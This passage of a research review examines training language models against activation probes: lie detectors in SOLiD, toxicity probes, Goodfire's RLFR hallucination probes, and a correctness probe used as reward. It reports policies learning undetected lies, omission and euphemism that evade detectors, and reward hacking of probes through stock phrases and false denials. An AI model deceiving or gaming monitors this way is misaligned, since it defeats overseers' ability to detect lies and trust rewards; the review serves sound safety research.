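The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. The penalty keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model from the previous stage, which rarely lied. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of the GRPO policy's responses were undetected lies at penalty weights below 0.05, but lying fell towards zero as the weight increased. When the detector caught about 91% of lies, the weight made much less difference. The policy trained with the weaker detector was therefore honest largely because of the KL penalty, which is a concern for reasoning models because developers often train them without one.

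A very weak penalty also produced repetitive text. At a weight of 0.001, every response followed the same template, which opened with the stage direction "Responding with caution" and the words "Initial reports suggest", followed by a vague phrase about the facts. At the default weight of 0.1, responses were varied and fluent, so a reviewer looking only for strange text would miss a policy that evaded the detector.

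DPO's deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and rose gradually as detection got worse, whereas GRPO's jumped to more than 85%. With a detection rate of about 90%, DPO policies produced deceptive responses less than 10% of the time, even at the weakest KL setting.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. DPO is off-policy here, meaning it learns from stored responses the policy did not write. It has only one truthful answer and one lie for each prompt, so it is hard to learn why some lies win and others lose. GRPO is on-policy and learns from the policy's own answers, so an evasive phrase that appears by chance in one answer becomes more likely in the next round.

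The paper's benchmark is a policy that lies exactly as often as the labels prefer the lie. At a detection rate of 82%, and with the corrected 12%, this policy would lie in $0.18\times0.73+0.82\times0.12$, or 23%, of responses. The DPO policy lied in only 15%, so it seems to have learned a general preference for honesty and little about which lies escape detection. Using the paper's 5% instead would lower the benchmark to 17% and make the gap look smaller than it was.

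GRPO and DPO differ in more than exploration, because GRPO also has an explicit reward model. Using the same reward model to rank stored responses for DPO would show how much of the difference in results comes from letting the policy generate its own responses.

### Larger models and subtler lies

Cundy and Gleave could not tell whether SOLiD would get better or worse with larger models, because larger models make better detectors but also reward models that may learn more from a few successful lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran SOLiD on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model.

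At a detection rate of 99%, the share of responses that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This decline with size was robust at detection rates of 80% and above, although the largest model had only one run. At lower detection rates, lying increased with size, as it had in 2025, but less steeply. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the main reasons for the difference from 2025 are the different KL control and shorter training of the reward model.

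As feared, larger reward models were more likely than smaller ones to score undetected lies above honest answers when the detection rate was 80% or below. Larger models still lied less after training, which Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute partly to their reference models being more honest to begin with. In a regression across their experiments, the reference model's deception rate and the reward model's preference for undetected lies predicted the final policy's lying about equally well. The trend towards less lying in larger models might not hold for one that starts out dishonest.

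To check whether changes inside the policy could have distorted these figures, they also trained new probes on the policy's own activations for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. The rates of undetected deception differed by no more than the usual variation between runs. They therefore found no sign of representation evasion, which fits a setup that never rewards the policy for changing its activations.

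In another test, the researchers usually got lies in the model's own style by instructing it to deceive, but it sometimes lied without being asked. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at the chosen cutoff it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. By the break-even formula, such lies would be worth 1.73 and 1.94 respectively, far more than the truth. A detection rate measured on blatant lies is therefore a poor guide to whether subtler lies would be rewarded more than truthful answers.

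The test data contained only 271 spontaneous lies for the smaller model, though, and 122 for the larger. Many misled by omission or euphemism, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't regard the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. But the disputed judgments showed that a policy under pressure to evade moves towards omission and euphemism, so the detector is weak on the kinds of lies such a policy tends to tell.

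The policies also picked up stylistic habits. Nearly all responses from the smallest Qwen model opened with "Unfortunately", often followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you", and many were truthful. Cundy and Gleave had used "Unfortunately", among other words, to disguise their handwritten lie. The reward model may have learned to reward the wording of bad news as well as the honesty that usually comes with it.

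### False alarms

Under standard SOLiD, a false positive only wastes an expert's time, because the expert still gives the truthful answer its reward of 1. A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, skips the expert and assigns every flagged response −1. With 60,000 lies, 60,000 truthful answers, an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, this saves 48,600 expert labels.

It also lowers the reward for honesty. If the detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of truthful answers, the truth earns $1-2f$ on average, and lying stops paying only when

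$$p>\frac{1+2f}{3}.$$

The threshold is still one third with no false alarms, and rises to two thirds with $f=0.5$. If the detector flags the truthful answer in a pair and misses the lie, the gap is three points and the label favours the lie 95% of the time.

Cundy and Gleave found that SOLiD-Defer worked about as well as SOLiD up to a detection rate of about 90%. At 95%, one policy lied much more, and they suggested that the false alarms had given the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce this increase, even with a detector that flagged 99% of lies and about half of all truthful answers. Their result is unsurprising, because truthful answers in that test still earned a higher average reward (about 0) than lies (about −0.97). A policy can also raise its reward under SOLiD-Defer by wording true answers so that they don't trigger the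 detector. This is harmless in itself but could make the detector less useful later.

False alarms become common when the detector's training data differs from the data it labels. The table gives the share of truthful DolusChat answers that the detector wrongly flagged when it caught 90% of lies, as measured by Hollinsworth and colleagues. MASK is a dataset about lying under pressure, and TrueFalseFacts contains simple factual statements.

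| Detector trained on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not tested |

A change in writing style was enough to make the lie detector flag truthful responses as lies. When a detector trained on text from commercial models judged responses that the 8-billion-parameter model had written for its own training, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at settings that caught most lies. Policies trained with these transferred detectors were about as honest as the others, so the main drawback was the extra expert time required.

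DolusChat is an easy test in one respect, because every lie contradicts facts in the prompt and a monitor that reads the text can spot it. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect such monitors to do better than probes here. A developer would most want a lie detector for lies that the text doesn't reveal, and neither study covers that case. DolusChat is a hard test in another respect, because every training example pairs a truthful answer with a lie, and the cheap reviewers always favour the lie. Real preference data would contain many pairs in which both answers are honest, and reviewers would also judge the quality of the answers.

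### Probe labels for toxicity

In the toxicity study by Wehner and Fritz, the DPO labels came from either a probe or an ordinary text classifier, and no reviewer preferred toxic replies. A toxic reply that the probe missed got no bonus for being toxic, so the policy had much less to gain from evasion than in SOLiD. The study is more informative about whether probes could still detect toxicity after training.

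The table gives the results for a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Before training, 23% of its replies were toxic. Wehner and Fritz fitted the held-out probes before training but did not use them for labels. They fitted the new probes to the trained model's activations.

| Source of labels | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
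| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three sets of labels reduced toxicity. The classifier's apparent advantage is three or four replies out of 100. The same classifier also measured the toxicity of the final replies, which favours the policy trained on its labels.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that probes worked better after training on probe labels because DPO encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads, since the model has to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. This explanation is incomplete because the model trained on classifier labels had to do the same. The DPO loss contains only the two replies and their probabilities, and it has the same form whichever detector chose the labels. A probe may pick pairs that differ along a direction the model already represents clearly, so that training disturbs that direction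 less. The result could also be due to chance, since the experiment used only one seed.

Whether ensembles helped is also uncertain. The ten probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, so averaging the probes should cancel some individual errors. The averaged labels did not reduce toxicity any further, but AUROC after training was highest with them. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary because a developer can recover the accuracy by fitting a new probe after training, but their DPO results don't support this. After training with one probe's labels, new probes did slightly worse than the held-out ones and much worse than new probes fitted after training with all ten probes' labels.

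The conclusion better fits Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning experiment, in which gradients passed through the probe. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 afterwards, compared with 0.974 in a run without the penalty, while new probes reached 0.973. Using ten probes in turn gave the same toxicity rate as using one, and new probes did no better afterwards. Wehner and Fritz think training mostly lowered all the probe's scores together without changing their order. If so, adjusting the cutoff would restore much of the accuracy.

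The penalty barely affected what the model wrote. Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the toxicity rate from 22% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. In a separate comparison of ways to combine ten probes, Wehner and Fritz raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000, and the rate stayed between 32% and 42%. The penalty acted only through the direct term, so it rewarded lower probe scores on the training text whether or not the model's own replies improved.

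## Probes on a frozen model used as rewards for factual accuracy

In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire rewarded a policy with probe scores without sending any gradient through the probes. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), probes on a frozen copy of the original model score the policy's text, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

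RLFR targets hallucinations, which are false or made-up factual claims. Checking a claim usually requires a web search, and a long answer can contain dozens of claims, so using these checks directly as rewards would be slow and expensive. Probes trained on one large batch of checks can predict their results cheaply. Goodfire presents the method as the start of a wider programme of guiding training with interpretability. The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* objects that optimising against an interpretability tool eventually degrades it.

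### From a doubtful claim to a reward

The policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google. To collect training data for the probes, the researchers had it answer about 21,000 questions four times each and told it to include as many names, dates and numbers as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and checked each one twice using web search. A verdict counted only if both checks agreed. Of roughly 5 million claims, 65% had support, 23% did not, and the rest remained undecided.

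Gemma then responded to the 1.1 million unsupported claims. It defended 39% of them, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, again with web search. These labels trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

| Probe | What it estimates | Layers it reads (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Which stretches of text make a factual claim | 20 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is a hallucination | 20 and 30 |
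| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the claim without adding an error | 20 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the part that was wrong | 20 and 30 |

Reinforcement learning then repeats the following steps:

1. The policy answers a question.
2. The frozen copy reads the answer. The localisation probe marks the claims, and the classification probe gives each one a probability of being a hallucination.
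3. If the probability is 0.7 or higher, the policy sees the answer up to that claim in a new context, with a note that a grader has flagged the claim as possibly false. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short continuation, called an intervention. It does this 32 times per claim.
4. The frozen copy reads each intervention, and the correction or retraction probe scores it.
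5. The policy makes interventions that score above their group's average more likely.

In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, the policy wrote that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series titles, some of them as a coach. The intervention began "actually, let me check that" and gave the correct total of seven, all won as a player.

Each update used 32,768 interventions, so the policy received nearly 12 million rewards over 360 updates.

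### What each safeguard blocks

Because the probes run on a frozen copy of the model, the policy can't earn reward by changing its own representations to evade them. RLFR also updates the policy only on its interventions, with the original answer as context, so the policy gets no reward for wording a false claim so that the localisation and classification probes miss it. This protects those two probes as monitors, but the policy does optimise against the correction and retraction probes.

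Those two can still misjudge text, and a policy might find strings of words that score highly but mean nothing. The frozen copy of Gemma therefore also acts as an ordinary judge that reads the intervention and answers questions about it. Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as the product of legibility, relevance and the probe's score. If the reward were a sum, a high probe score could make up for gibberish, but in a product a zero for legibility cancels it. The detailed rules work more like a series of gates:

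- An illegible, badly formatted or overlong intervention gets −0.2.
- An intervention that is too vague, or that mentions "the student" or "the grader" from its instructions, gets 0.
- An intervention gets 0 if the judge thinks it does something other than what the policy declared. The policy therefore can't label a retraction as a correction to collect the higher reward for corrections.
- Any other correction or retraction gets a reward based on its probe's score.

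With $p_c$ and $p_r$ for the correction and retraction probes' scores, those rewards are

$$r_{\text{correct}}=\mathrm{clip}(p_c),\qquad r_{\text{retract}}=0.65\,\mathrm{clip}(p_r-\lambda),$$

where clip limits a value to between 0.1 and 0.95. A second, stricter judge checks whether a correction is as specific as the claim it replaces, and caps its reward at 0.65 if it is not. Without this check, the policy could replace a wrong birth date with "the late 20th century" and earn full reward.

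The 0.65 and λ in the second formula deal with the temptation to retract everything. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions succeeded but only 15% of its corrections did, so disowning every flagged claim would have been a reliable way to earn reward. The researchers wanted 60% corrections and 40% retractions. If $\hat r$ is the current share of retractions, each step changes λ by

$$0.2\,(\hat r-0.4),$$

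so retracting becomes less profitable whenever the policy does it too often.

With λ = 0, a retraction with a probe score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.585, so the policy should attempt a correction only if its expected score is higher than that. With λ = 0.5, the same retraction receives only 0.26, so a correction with an expected score of 0.3 is the better choice. The constraint prevents blanket retraction, but it can also push the policy to guess at a correction instead of retracting.

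This table shows the effects of both the incentive and the constraint during training. It gives averages over three seeds, with one intervention per flagged claim and the original answer left unchanged. The second and third columns are shares of the hallucinations that the monitoring probes caught. The last column is the share of wrongly flagged true claims that the policy kept.

| Updates | Fixed | Correctly retracted | True claims left standing |
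|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 37.1% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 5.4% |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 13.5% | 42.8% | 0.1% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 0.1% |

By update 60, the policy had switched heavily to retractions and was fixing fewer claims than before training. By update 96, successful retractions had fallen by more than half and fixes had nearly quadrupled. Corrections still often failed at the end of training. If the policy kept to the 60:40 split in this test, about 28% of its corrections of real hallucinations succeeded.

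Prasad and colleagues also count the probes' simplicity as a safeguard, but these probes are more complex than the single directions used for sycophancy and lying. The localisation probe is a four-layer transformer, and the correction probe has 32 parallel attention steps and about 8 million weights. Eight million weights is tiny compared with a reward model's 12 billion parameters, but probably enough to learn some fairly specific cues.

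A KL penalty provides weaker protection. The reference model was replaced with the current policy every 192 updates, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift but did not limit how far the policy could move from the original model.

### Where the 58% comes from

The main result, a 58% fall in hallucinations on 999 test questions, comes from the whole system. The probes keep running at test time, and the system adds each intervention to the answer before the policy continues writing. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 interventions. The system picks the most common type of action among them, then uses the highest-scoring intervention of that type.

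| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy without interventions | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Interventions placed in the answer | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting direct fixes | 7.4 | 13 points |

The last step is a net figure because the policy fixed or correctly retracted about 3.1 hallucinations per answer but also wrongly retracted about 0.9 true claims. A retracted hallucination counts as resolved even though the false statement stays in the answer, followed by the retraction. Using one intervention per claim instead of 32 gives a total reduction of 57%, so the extra samples add little.

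Much of the improvement does not require training. The original Gemma, monitored by the same probes and with its own interventions inserted into its answers, already had 31% fewer hallucinations. Of that reduction, 26 percentage points came from the effect on later text, although only about a fifth of its interventions on real hallucinations succeeded. Interrupting the model to question a claim seems to reduce later hallucinations even when the intervention itself fails. The researchers suspect that interruptions shift the model's implicit estimate of what kind of text it is writing, but they have not established the mechanism.

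The 10-point improvement in the policy itself is more surprising, because training never rewarded the original answers. Practice at correcting claims apparently also made the policy more accurate when first making them. The number of claims per answer barely changed, from 63.6 before training to 63.4 after, so the policy did not hallucinate less simply by claiming less. The claims could still have become vaguer, so the researchers also had Gemini compare answers blind for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. It preferred the trained policy's answers in 50.9% of 999 pairs. This is some evidence that the answers did not become vaguer, but the test may be too coarse to detect a small loss of detail, since Gemini did not clearly favour the trained policy's answers even though they had 10% fewer hallucinations.

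With interventions in the answer, the number of claims fell to 59.1. This drop explains only a small part of the in-context effect, since hallucinations fell by 45% per answer and by 41% per claim before counting direct fixes.

The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on claims that Gemini had marked out. Its task is harder in use, because the localisation probe has to find the claims and both probes read the trained policy's activations instead of the original model's. When interventions were added to the answer, 85% of flagged claims were real hallucinations, and the probes caught 56% of all hallucinations. When the answer stayed unchanged, the figures were 88% and 61%. Missed hallucinations therefore limit the system about as much as poor corrections do.

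Cost was the main reason for using probes. Grading the interventions in the first 300 updates with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, at $35 per thousand web searches. The probes and judges needed $3,818 of computing time, about 90 times less. (In a blog post, Prasad and colleagues put the cost of all 360 updates at roughly $2,500, which is hard to reconcile with $3,818 for the first 300.) This comparison leaves out the labels needed to train the probes, which would have cost roughly $60,000 at the same search price. Including them brings the saving on a single run closer to fivefold, though later runs could reuse the probes.

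Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little. The largest fall was on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 26.3% to 27.3%. But some of the baselines are suspiciously low. The researchers measured 23.3% for the original Gemma on MATH, where Google reports 83.8%. If their test missed most of the model's ability, it could also have missed some damage to it.

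About 3% of answers went badly wrong when interventions were inserted into the text. In one, the policy was explaining a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, when it wrongly wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Training never included answers that already contained interventions, which may be why the policy handled them poorly.

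### Evidence on reward hacking

Over reinforcement learning, the share of caught hallucinations that the policy fixed or correctly retracted rose from 17% to 52%, as graded by Gemini, which did not supply the rewards. This is the best evidence against wholesale hacking, because a policy that had mainly learned to exploit the reward probes would not have improved this much.

Best-of-N sampling gave similar results. With the original Gemma, choosing among 256 interventions raised the success rate from 17% to 34% when the probes scored them, but only to 22% when Gemma rated its own interventions from 1 to 10. The success rate with the probes kept rising with N, with no sign that stronger selection was mostly picking interventions the probes had overrated. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's written ratings hallucinated more than before. Gemma's activations therefore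 provided a more useful reward than its written ratings, although the researchers did not repeat that training run with their final setup.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether training had disturbed the representations the probes read. They ran best-of-32 on the trained policy's interventions twice, once with the policy's own activations and once with the original model's. The fix rate was 22.9% and the correct retraction rate 32.4% with the policy's activations, against 22.7% and 32.7% with the original model's. The probes seem to have ranked interventions about equally well on either set. But best-of-N depends only on the ranking, so this test would not detect a uniform shift in the scores. It also isn't very sensitive, because choosing among 32 samples with the probes raised the total success rate by only three points over a single sample.

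The monitoring probes give more direct evidence because they use a fixed cutoff. They caught 62% of hallucinations in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained policy's, with about the same number of false alarms. If drift had pushed many hallucinations below the cutoff, the probes should have caught a smaller share of them in the trained policy's answers.

In their blog post, the researchers conclude that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment does not support that comparison, because the frozen copy removed any reward for changing representations. It does show that nearly 12 million rewards caused little damage as a side effect. The paper's claim that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe is more defensible, because evading a probe on a frozen copy means semantic evasion, which the policy did have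 an incentive to try.

In one clear case, the policy raised its reward by doing the wrong thing. About one in eight claims flagged by the monitor is true, and the right response is to maintain it. The original model did so 37% of the time, and the trained policy almost never did. This is because the reward rules cover only corrections and retractions. An intervention that the judge classifies as maintaining the claim gets 0, while even the worst correction that passes the judge gets 0.1. The reward probes could not compensate, because their training examples contained only responses to false claims. A more expensive reward based on Gemini's full grading scheme would have discouraged this, because that scheme counts disowning a true claim as a failure.

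The correction probe also makes mistakes that could lead to high rewards. Prasad and colleagues show one failed correction that scored 0.785. A retraction can get at most about 0.62, and this correction would still get 0.65 if the strict judge considered it too vague. One such example is not alarming, since about a fifth of corrections with that score should fail if the probe is well calibrated. It would be more concerning if failed corrections scored higher as training went on. The researchers could check this by comparing the probe's average score with Gemini's success rate at each stage, but they report only the success rate.

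The paper's 20 randomly chosen interventions suggest what the policy may have learned to exploit. Twelve are corrections, and ten of those begin by denying that something exists, usually before making a safe general statement. For example, after citing a nonexistent 1984 book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, the policy wrote that no such book was known and that Valiant's contributions had appeared in research papers. Gemini graded this as fixed, although the policy did not name the 1984 paper it had probably confused with a book.

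Denial is likely to be correct when the flagged name is invented, but the policy also made false denials about real people and companies. It denied that the comedian Marc Maron had published any book and that a real maker of surgical instruments had been a prominent early firm. In all four failed retractions, it also cast doubt on something true, including two real Supreme Court cases. The sample is small, and there is no matching random sample from the original model, so training may not have created this habit. The reward could still encourage it, because a denial followed by a general statement can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

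Training may also have been too short for the policy to find worse exploits. Between updates 300 and 360, the success rate fell from 56% to 52%, and hallucinations in the policy's own answers rose from 15.6 to 15.8. These changes could be noise, or the ratio constraint could have caused them, since fixes increased while correct retractions declined. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might make evading the probe easier than learning the behaviour.

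Another weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, using largely the same instructions. The evaluation can catch text that fools the probes but doesn't fool Gemini. If Gemini is too lenient, the probes learn to reward the same mistakes and the evaluation counts them as successes. For example, in one of the 20 examples, the policy wrote that the cosmetics company Natura relied on teams "rather than a single, identifiable 'nose'". Gemini's search found that Natura has a prominent in-house perfumer, but Gemini still graded the correction as fixed. The researchers manually checked more than 500 random examples of Gemini's labels and grades, but did not publish how often they agreed with them.

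## A correctness probe used first to select answers and then as the reward

In the factuality case, the probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, and a judge could cancel their reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, tried a probe without either safeguard. The probe worked well for choosing among a model's answers, but accuracy collapsed when they made it the whole reward. This was a student project for a Stanford course, and the reward experiments used one task and one model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

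The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Each problem gives three or four numbers and a target, and the model must write an equation that uses every number exactly once to reach the target. A program called the verifier scores a correct equation 1, a well-formed but wrong one 0.1, and anything else 0. The researchers could therefore measure exactly when the probe's score stopped tracking correctness.

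The starting model, fine-tuned on worked examples, solved about 29% of problems. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on the verifier's score, it solved about 55%. The training algorithm, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), resembles GRPO but compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

### Choosing among answers

The probe is a logistic regression on layer 16 of the verifier-trained model. It reads the token that ends the model's reasoning, just before the answer, and predicts whether the answer will be correct. Its AUROC on held-out problems was 0.982, compared with 0.912 for a probe on the model before reinforcement learning. The same method gave 0.974 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

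When the probe picked the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose 12.1 points, from 54.9% to 67.0%, and the larger model gained 8.6 points. Sampling until an answer scored above 0.95 was equally accurate and took 6.3 samples on average. When the model answered only the half of the problems with the highest probe scores, it got 98% of them right.

The probe's AUROC of 0.982 partly measures how well it separates easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same problem. Within single problems, the average AUROC was 0.927. Selection also can't help when all 16 answers are wrong. These two limits help explain why the gain was only 12 points.

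Larger experiments also support using activations for selection. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a scorer called SWIFT. It applies a linear function to each token's activations from all layers to produce a score and a weight, then takes the weighted average of the scores over the response. The version for Llama-3.1-8B has about 270,000 parameters. The table compares it with reward models that read text, on competition problems from the MATH dataset. With a single answer per problem, Llama was right 47.2% of the time.

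| Scorer | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 52.2% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| Eurus, 7 billion, fine-tuned for these tasks | 51.8% | 53.0% | 50.2% |
| Starling, 7 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

SWIFT had the advantage of training on 6,000 questions from the same dataset, but so did the fine-tuned Eurus model.

Some of the text reward models did worse as the number of candidates grew. On algebra word problems, the original Eurus model picked a correct answer from another language model's outputs 48.4% of the time with four candidates and 27.2% with 64. Picking at random would have given about 56.6%. SWIFT improved from 75.2% to 78.0% in the same test, but its accuracy on MATH with a 3-billion-parameter Llama fell from 54.6% to 53.6% between 16 and 64 candidates.

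*TrajSelector* (2025) uses a small verifier that reads the activations at the end of each reasoning step, and reports a 4.61% accuracy gain over majority voting with 32 candidates. *HSRM* (2026) also reads activations at the boundaries between steps.

A selector like this is most useful where no program can check the answer. In Countdown, the verifier could have picked out any correct equation without the probe. A probe for catching reward hacking was similarly unnecessary in an informal 2026 experiment, which trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with a faulty checker that also accepted one particular wrong value. The model didn't find the loophole until the prompt displayed that value and gave an example of copying it. Accuracy then fell from 64% to zero in about five steps. A probe detected the hacks with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the value in the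 prompt caught all of them. When the checker also required written working, no hack emerged that would have needed a probe to detect.

### The same probe as the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy next replaced the verifier's score with the probe's predicted probability of a correct answer. They did two runs of 100 steps each, one starting from the verifier-trained model and the other from the fine-tuned model.

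| Starting model | Probe's score during training | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier-trained | 0.45 → 0.99 | 55.0% → 23.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.47 → 0.99 | 29.0% → 7.3% |

The paper reports losses of 25 and 22 points. The first figure comes from the training log, where the verifier's score fell from 0.572 to 0.321, but the loss on held-out problems was 31 points. The log probably records the average score, including the 0.1 given for well-formed wrong answers. Removing that credit from the two runs' final scores gives accuracies of about 25% and 7%, close to the held-out results.

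In the first run, the verifier's score barely changed for 20 steps while the probe's score rose. The verifier's score then fell from 0.53 at step 40 to 0.39 at step 60. In the second run, the verifier's score was already falling by step 20, perhaps because the probe came from a different model's activations. Stopping the first run early would have avoided the collapse but gained almost nothing, since in the published log the verifier's score never rose more than about a point above its starting value.

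The policy from the second run had learned to write in stock phrases. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds, such as "let me", "step by step" and "this works". At least three kinds appeared in 15% of the verifier-trained model's responses before probe training, and in all of the second run's responses afterwards. Given the numbers 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, this policy announced a step-by-step analysis and then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

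It is likely that the probe relied on several cues that usually occurred together, and that the policy learned to produce the easy ones without the rest. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the probe had picked up the style of correct solutions and not the mathematics, which is too strong a claim. In the verifier-trained model's responses, the number of stock phrases had a correlation of only 0.32 with correctness. That alone would give an AUROC of about 0.7, so the probe must have used other information to reach 0.98. Adding the phrases to fixed wrong solutions and rerunning the probe would show how much they raise the score.

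Another weakness is that the probe reads the end of the reasoning, so nothing the policy writes afterwards can change the score. A wrong equation earns the same reward as a right one if the reasoning before it is the same. Moving the probe to the end of the answer would at least have let the equation affect the reward.

This also casts doubt on the paper's account of the first run, which says the policy exploited the probe by rambling (writing many answers in a row). Those answers come after the token the probe reads. An appendix traces the rambling to a bug in the evaluation code and notes that sampling during training stopped after the first answer.

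The activations came from what the paper calls a frozen reference model, but the training code reloaded that model each round from the latest checkpoint, making it a recent copy of the policy. Changes in the policy's representations could therefore raise later rewards. In the paper, "gradient access" means that the probe's score influences the update, not that gradients passed through the probe. The experiment can't separate semantic evasion from representation evasion because Yeung and Ramaswamy did not also score the final responses on the original model's activations.

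### Prediction and causation

Yeung and Ramaswamy used steering to test whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. They added a vector in the probe's direction to the activation at the end of the reasoning, let the model continue, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy after adding a vector of equal size in a random direction. They did this before and after the first probe-reward run, with about 97 partial responses each time.

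| Strength of push | Before: probe / random | After: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% / 63.9% | 25.3% / 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% / 57.7% | 25.3% / 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% / 54.6% | 17.5% / 22.7% |

Before this training, the probe's direction had no consistent advantage over the random one. Afterwards, its advantage was 8.3 points at strength 1. A second direction, which also predicted correctness but had not served as the reward, had no such advantage. Yeung and Ramaswamy infer that training made the probe's direction a partial cause of the model's accuracy.

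I don't think the data can support this. The 8.3-point lead over the random direction is about eight problems, with a standard error of roughly six points. Steering along the probe's direction improved on no steering by only 1.6 points, so most of the lead came from the random direction doing worse than no steering. At strength 2 the lead reversed. The "null band" that the paper compares the result with is just the range of the three differences measured before training.

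Other work better supports the absence of an effect before training. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a version of Countdown in which the model can abandon a line of search and go back. Probes predicted the final answer's correctness with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning. The researchers then steered the model with three kinds of direction at many layers and positions. In their main test on attention heads, no setting fixed more than 5 of 256 answers, and the settings that fixed 5 also made three or four correct answers wrong. Even vectors optimised to make a correct answer more likely did not help consistently.

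Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a truth probe for a 9-billion-parameter model into sparse autoencoder features. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped only about 12% with those that mattered most to the model's output. Removing features important to both the probe and the output changed up to 27% of outputs, while removing the same number of features important only to the probe changed 6%.

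Some correctness directions have causal effects. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), steering changed a 7-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate by 9.1 points on questions about common misconceptions. The model may already have the right answers to such questions available, but in an arithmetic puzzle, steering towards "correct" can't supply an equation that the model hasn't found.

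Even if a probe's direction is causal, that does not make the probe safe to use as a reward, because the policy could find text that raises the score in some other way. A probe with no causal role can still be excellent at selecting answers, because selection only requires its score to correlate with correctness on text the model already writes.

### Combining the probe with a verifier

Yeung and Ramaswamy tested two ways to keep the verifier in training and proposed a third. One was to multiply the verifier's score $v$ by the probe's score $s$:

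$$r = v\,s.$$

Suppose the policy learns a style that gives every response a probe score of 0.99. If the probe score alone is the reward, right and wrong answers both earn 0.99, so the reward doesn't favour accuracy. If the probe score is multiplied by the verifier's score, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one at most 0.099. The verifier checks correctness, which is also what the probe predicts, whereas the other factors in the factuality case checked legibility and relevance.

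The product still gives the policy an incentive to change its style. The policy could triple the reward for a right answer by adding phrases that raise the probe score from 0.3 to 0.9. The researchers did not report how often this policy used the stock phrases. Its first answers were right 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the model trained on the verifier alone. This difference was not significant in their more cautious analysis, which used one response per problem (p ≈ 0.18). The experiment is therefore evidence that the product avoided the collapse, but not that adding the probe improved on the verifier alone.

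A yes-or-no gate weakens the incentive to change style. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used one to discourage "reasoning theater", which is text a model writes after it could already have given the right answer. They cut responses off after each step, made the model answer immediately, and labeled every step after the first correct answer as theater. They trained a probe on a frozen copy of the base model to predict these labels, and during GRPO they gave no reward to any response whose average score was above a cutoff. Fooling this probe can only preserve the reward for a correct answer, and lowering the score further below the cutoff adds no reward.

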